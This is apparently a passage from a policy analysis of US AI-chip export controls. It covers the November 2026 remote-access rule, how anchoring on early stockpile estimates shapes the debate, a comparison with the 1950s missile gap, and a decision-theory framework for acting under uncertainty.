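BIS (2026) also announced the November 2026 rule on remote access, the largest tightening of the period, without naming a company or giving a number of chips. It said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips in other countries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) reported that the agency had not quantified the problem. BIS added, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, so any estimates they used may not be in BIS's files.

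Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires exporters to get a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Cloud companies can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several sites, because the rule counts linked data centres together. The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies.

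"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Using Epoch's 4-bit speed for the B300, the limit equals about 220 B300s, less than a tenth of the cluster that Unemployment Labs estimates for Kimi K3. A limit this low covers a serious training cluster whether its true size was 1,000 chips or 8,000, so setting it did not require resolving most of the disagreement about numbers.

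The House committee had recommended remote access controls 19 months earlier, and Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using chips in Thailand four months earlier. Either may have influenced the rule, but its stated grounds rest on a practice that no longer needed proving, since Chinese companies openly rented chips abroad and US rules largely allowed it.

Almost immediately, the rule reportedly led Moonshot to drop its $150 million plan to use Blackwells in Indonesia. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, so the rule's full effect will not be visible until 2027.

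### Why the first number lasts

The committee's newsletter shows how caveats get lost when a figure is repeated, and a rushed legislative calendar makes this worse. Congress passes a defence bill every year, usually in December, and a chip measure that misses it may have to wait another year. On 4 December 2026, Nanos and colleagues published their estimate of 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips in China. News came out the same day that congressional leaders had agreed to add a Blackwell ban to the bill. The negotiators can't have relied on an estimate published after they had agreed, but anyone who wants to use it in the final vote has only days to check it, much less time than it took to produce.

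Secrecy can also make a figure hard to check, whether it is true or false. An official who has seen intelligence about a stockpile can tell lawmakers that the reported number is right, and they can't ask an outside analyst to look at the evidence. An official who has seen intelligence that the number is wrong may be unable to correct it in public.

People also give too much weight to the first number they hear, even when they know it is arbitrary. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then guessed what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The 50,000 estimate was an analyst's judgment, not an arbitrary number, but it has influenced the debate in a similar way. The House committee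 added to it, and even Reuters' sources, who thought DeepSeek had far fewer H100s, compared their number to 50,000.

Finally, a high figure helps both those who want tighter controls and those who want to sell more chips, so neither side has much reason to ask whether it is too high. In January 2025 the House committee's leaders complained that others were already using DeepSeek's success to argue that export controls didn't work.

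### The missile gap

American politics has been through something similar before, with the difference that the secret evidence is now public. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was about to have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Declassified National Intelligence Estimates, the US intelligence agencies' joint assessments, show how the official numbers changed:

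| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers by mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Between 100 and 500, depending on when the first ones were ready |
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |

The 1957 estimate came two months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It was largely a judgment of what Soviet factories could build, because the agencies had hardly any information about what the factories were building. Air Force intelligence, whose service wanted more missiles, usually argued for higher figures than the Army and Navy.

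President Eisenhower had some reason to doubt the gap. U-2 spy planes had not found the expected missile bases, but the flights were secret and had photographed only parts of the Soviet Union. He sped up American missile programmes but resisted demands to do much more. In December 1957 the NATO allies agreed in principle to host American medium-range missiles in Europe.

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In March 1961, as president, he asked Congress to raise the planned number of Polaris missile submarines from 19 to 29 and to double the capacity for producing Minuteman missiles. The gap was not his only reason for the build-up, since missiles on submarines and in underground silos were also more likely to survive a surprise attack.

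The first successful Corona spy satellite returned its film in August 1960, and over the following year Corona satellites photographed most of the places where the missing bases could have been. Congress had already funded Kennedy's submarines by September 1961, when a new estimate made "a sharp downward revision", to between a sixth and a twentieth of the forecast from nineteen months earlier.

The claim that Huawei could make a few million chips in 2026 is the closest parallel in the chip debate to the 1957 estimate. Both were forecasts of production based on what factories might be able to do, and each influenced a decision before anyone could check it. The claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips is a weaker parallel because it was about the present.

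Chip stockpiles differ from the missile gap in bigger ways. Missile bases were large, fixed and distinctive, so one good photograph could show whether a base existed. No satellite can count chips inside a building, and no comparable source of evidence is on the way. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted about his missiles, while Chinese developers mostly keep quiet about their restricted chips. The missile gap also turned out not to exist, whereas the guilty pleas and the Blackwell fingerprints show that chip smuggling does, and only its size is in doubt. Dismissing a chip estimate as "another missile gap" assumes that the estimate is wrong without showing it.

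### When to act before confirmation

Deciding to wait for proof can be a mistake, because a developer that really is training models on smuggled chips can keep using them during the investigation. Decision theory offers a simple rule for how sure a government needs to be before it acts. If a measure does harm C whether or not the claim is true, and prevents harm L if the claim is true, it is worth taking when the probability of the claim is greater than C/L.

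As an invented example, take a restriction that would cost American companies $200 million over a year. If the claim is true, it would prevent harm that the government values at $1 billion:

200 million ÷ 1 billion = 20%

At a probability of 30%, the expected benefit is $300 million, so the restriction is worth its cost even though the claim is probably false. A regulator can act on odds that would never justify a conviction in court because it is deciding whether to accept a risk, rather than whether to punish someone.

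People who want the restriction can influence all three numbers. Suppose an analyst starts with a probability of 5% and then reads a report with a likelihood ratio of 3. The probability rises to 14%, which is too low to act on. If a lobbyist presents the same report under another name and the analyst counts it twice, the probability rises to 32%, well above the level needed to act.

L is even easier to manipulate because nobody can measure it. If a Chinese developer finishing a model three months sooner costs the United States $250 million, the threshold in the example rises to 80%. If it costs $4 billion, the threshold falls to 5%. Someone who describes the loss as a military defeat can justify almost any measure on almost any rumour, and those who want to sell can make losing the Chinese market to Huawei sound just as disastrous. A government can at least run the calculation backwards to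 find how much harm it would have to expect, then ask whether it believes that figure. Nvidia's charge for unsold H20 stock, for example, was $4.5 billion. If that had been the only cost of the restriction, officials who gave their fears a 50% chance of being right would have needed to expect at least $9 billion of harm without the restriction to justify it.

The rule also leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence. Suppose, in the example, that the harm builds up evenly over the year and that an investigation will settle the claim in three months. If the full $200 million is due on the first day, acting now at a probability of 30% has an expected gain of $100 million. Waiting gives up a quarter of the benefit but avoids wasting the money if the claim is false:

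0.30 × (750 million − 200 million) = $165 million

So waiting is better, although 30% is above the threshold. The answer changes if the cost is also spread over the year and the government can drop the measure as soon as the claim fails:

| | Act now | Wait three months |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost due at the start | $100 million | $165 million |
| Cost spread over the year, measure easy to drop | $205 million | $180 million |

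Uncertainty about a figure favours measures that a government can undo. A licence requirement is fairly easy to lift, though Nvidia can't recover the sales it missed, and Chinese customers who have moved to Huawei may not come back. Renting out chips is harder to undo, because a cloud company can cut off a customer in a day but can't take back a model the customer has already trained. Selling chips is the hardest to undo, since the United States has no practical way to recall an H200 from a data centre in Shanghai. The officials who accepted the figure of a few million Huawei chips therefore had more reason than most to check it first.

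Some measures are hard to reverse in practice even when the formal procedure is easy. In 1961 Kennedy's advisers reviewed the plan to put medium-range missiles in Turkey. Many of them thought the missiles had little military use, but they advised against cancelling the plan because doing so after a tense summit with Khrushchev might look weak. Taking DeepSeek off the Entity List could be awkward for the same reason, whatever later evidence showed.

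Policymakers also need the probability of the specific claim their policy depends on. The chance that Moonshot rented Blackwells abroad is high, which is relevant to a rule on remote access. Penalties for hoarding smuggled chips would depend on whether it owned at least 1,000 of them, and the chance of that is much lower. Likewise, proof that DeepSeek had smuggled H100s would have been a good reason to spend more on enforcement, but a poor reason to restrict the H20, which it could buy legally.

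Officials need little certainty to take the cheapest measures. A request for a supplier's sales records might cost $100,000 in staff time. A 0.1% chance of exposing a $100 million diversion would be enough to justify that cost, and the supplier's response may also show whether more expensive measures are needed.
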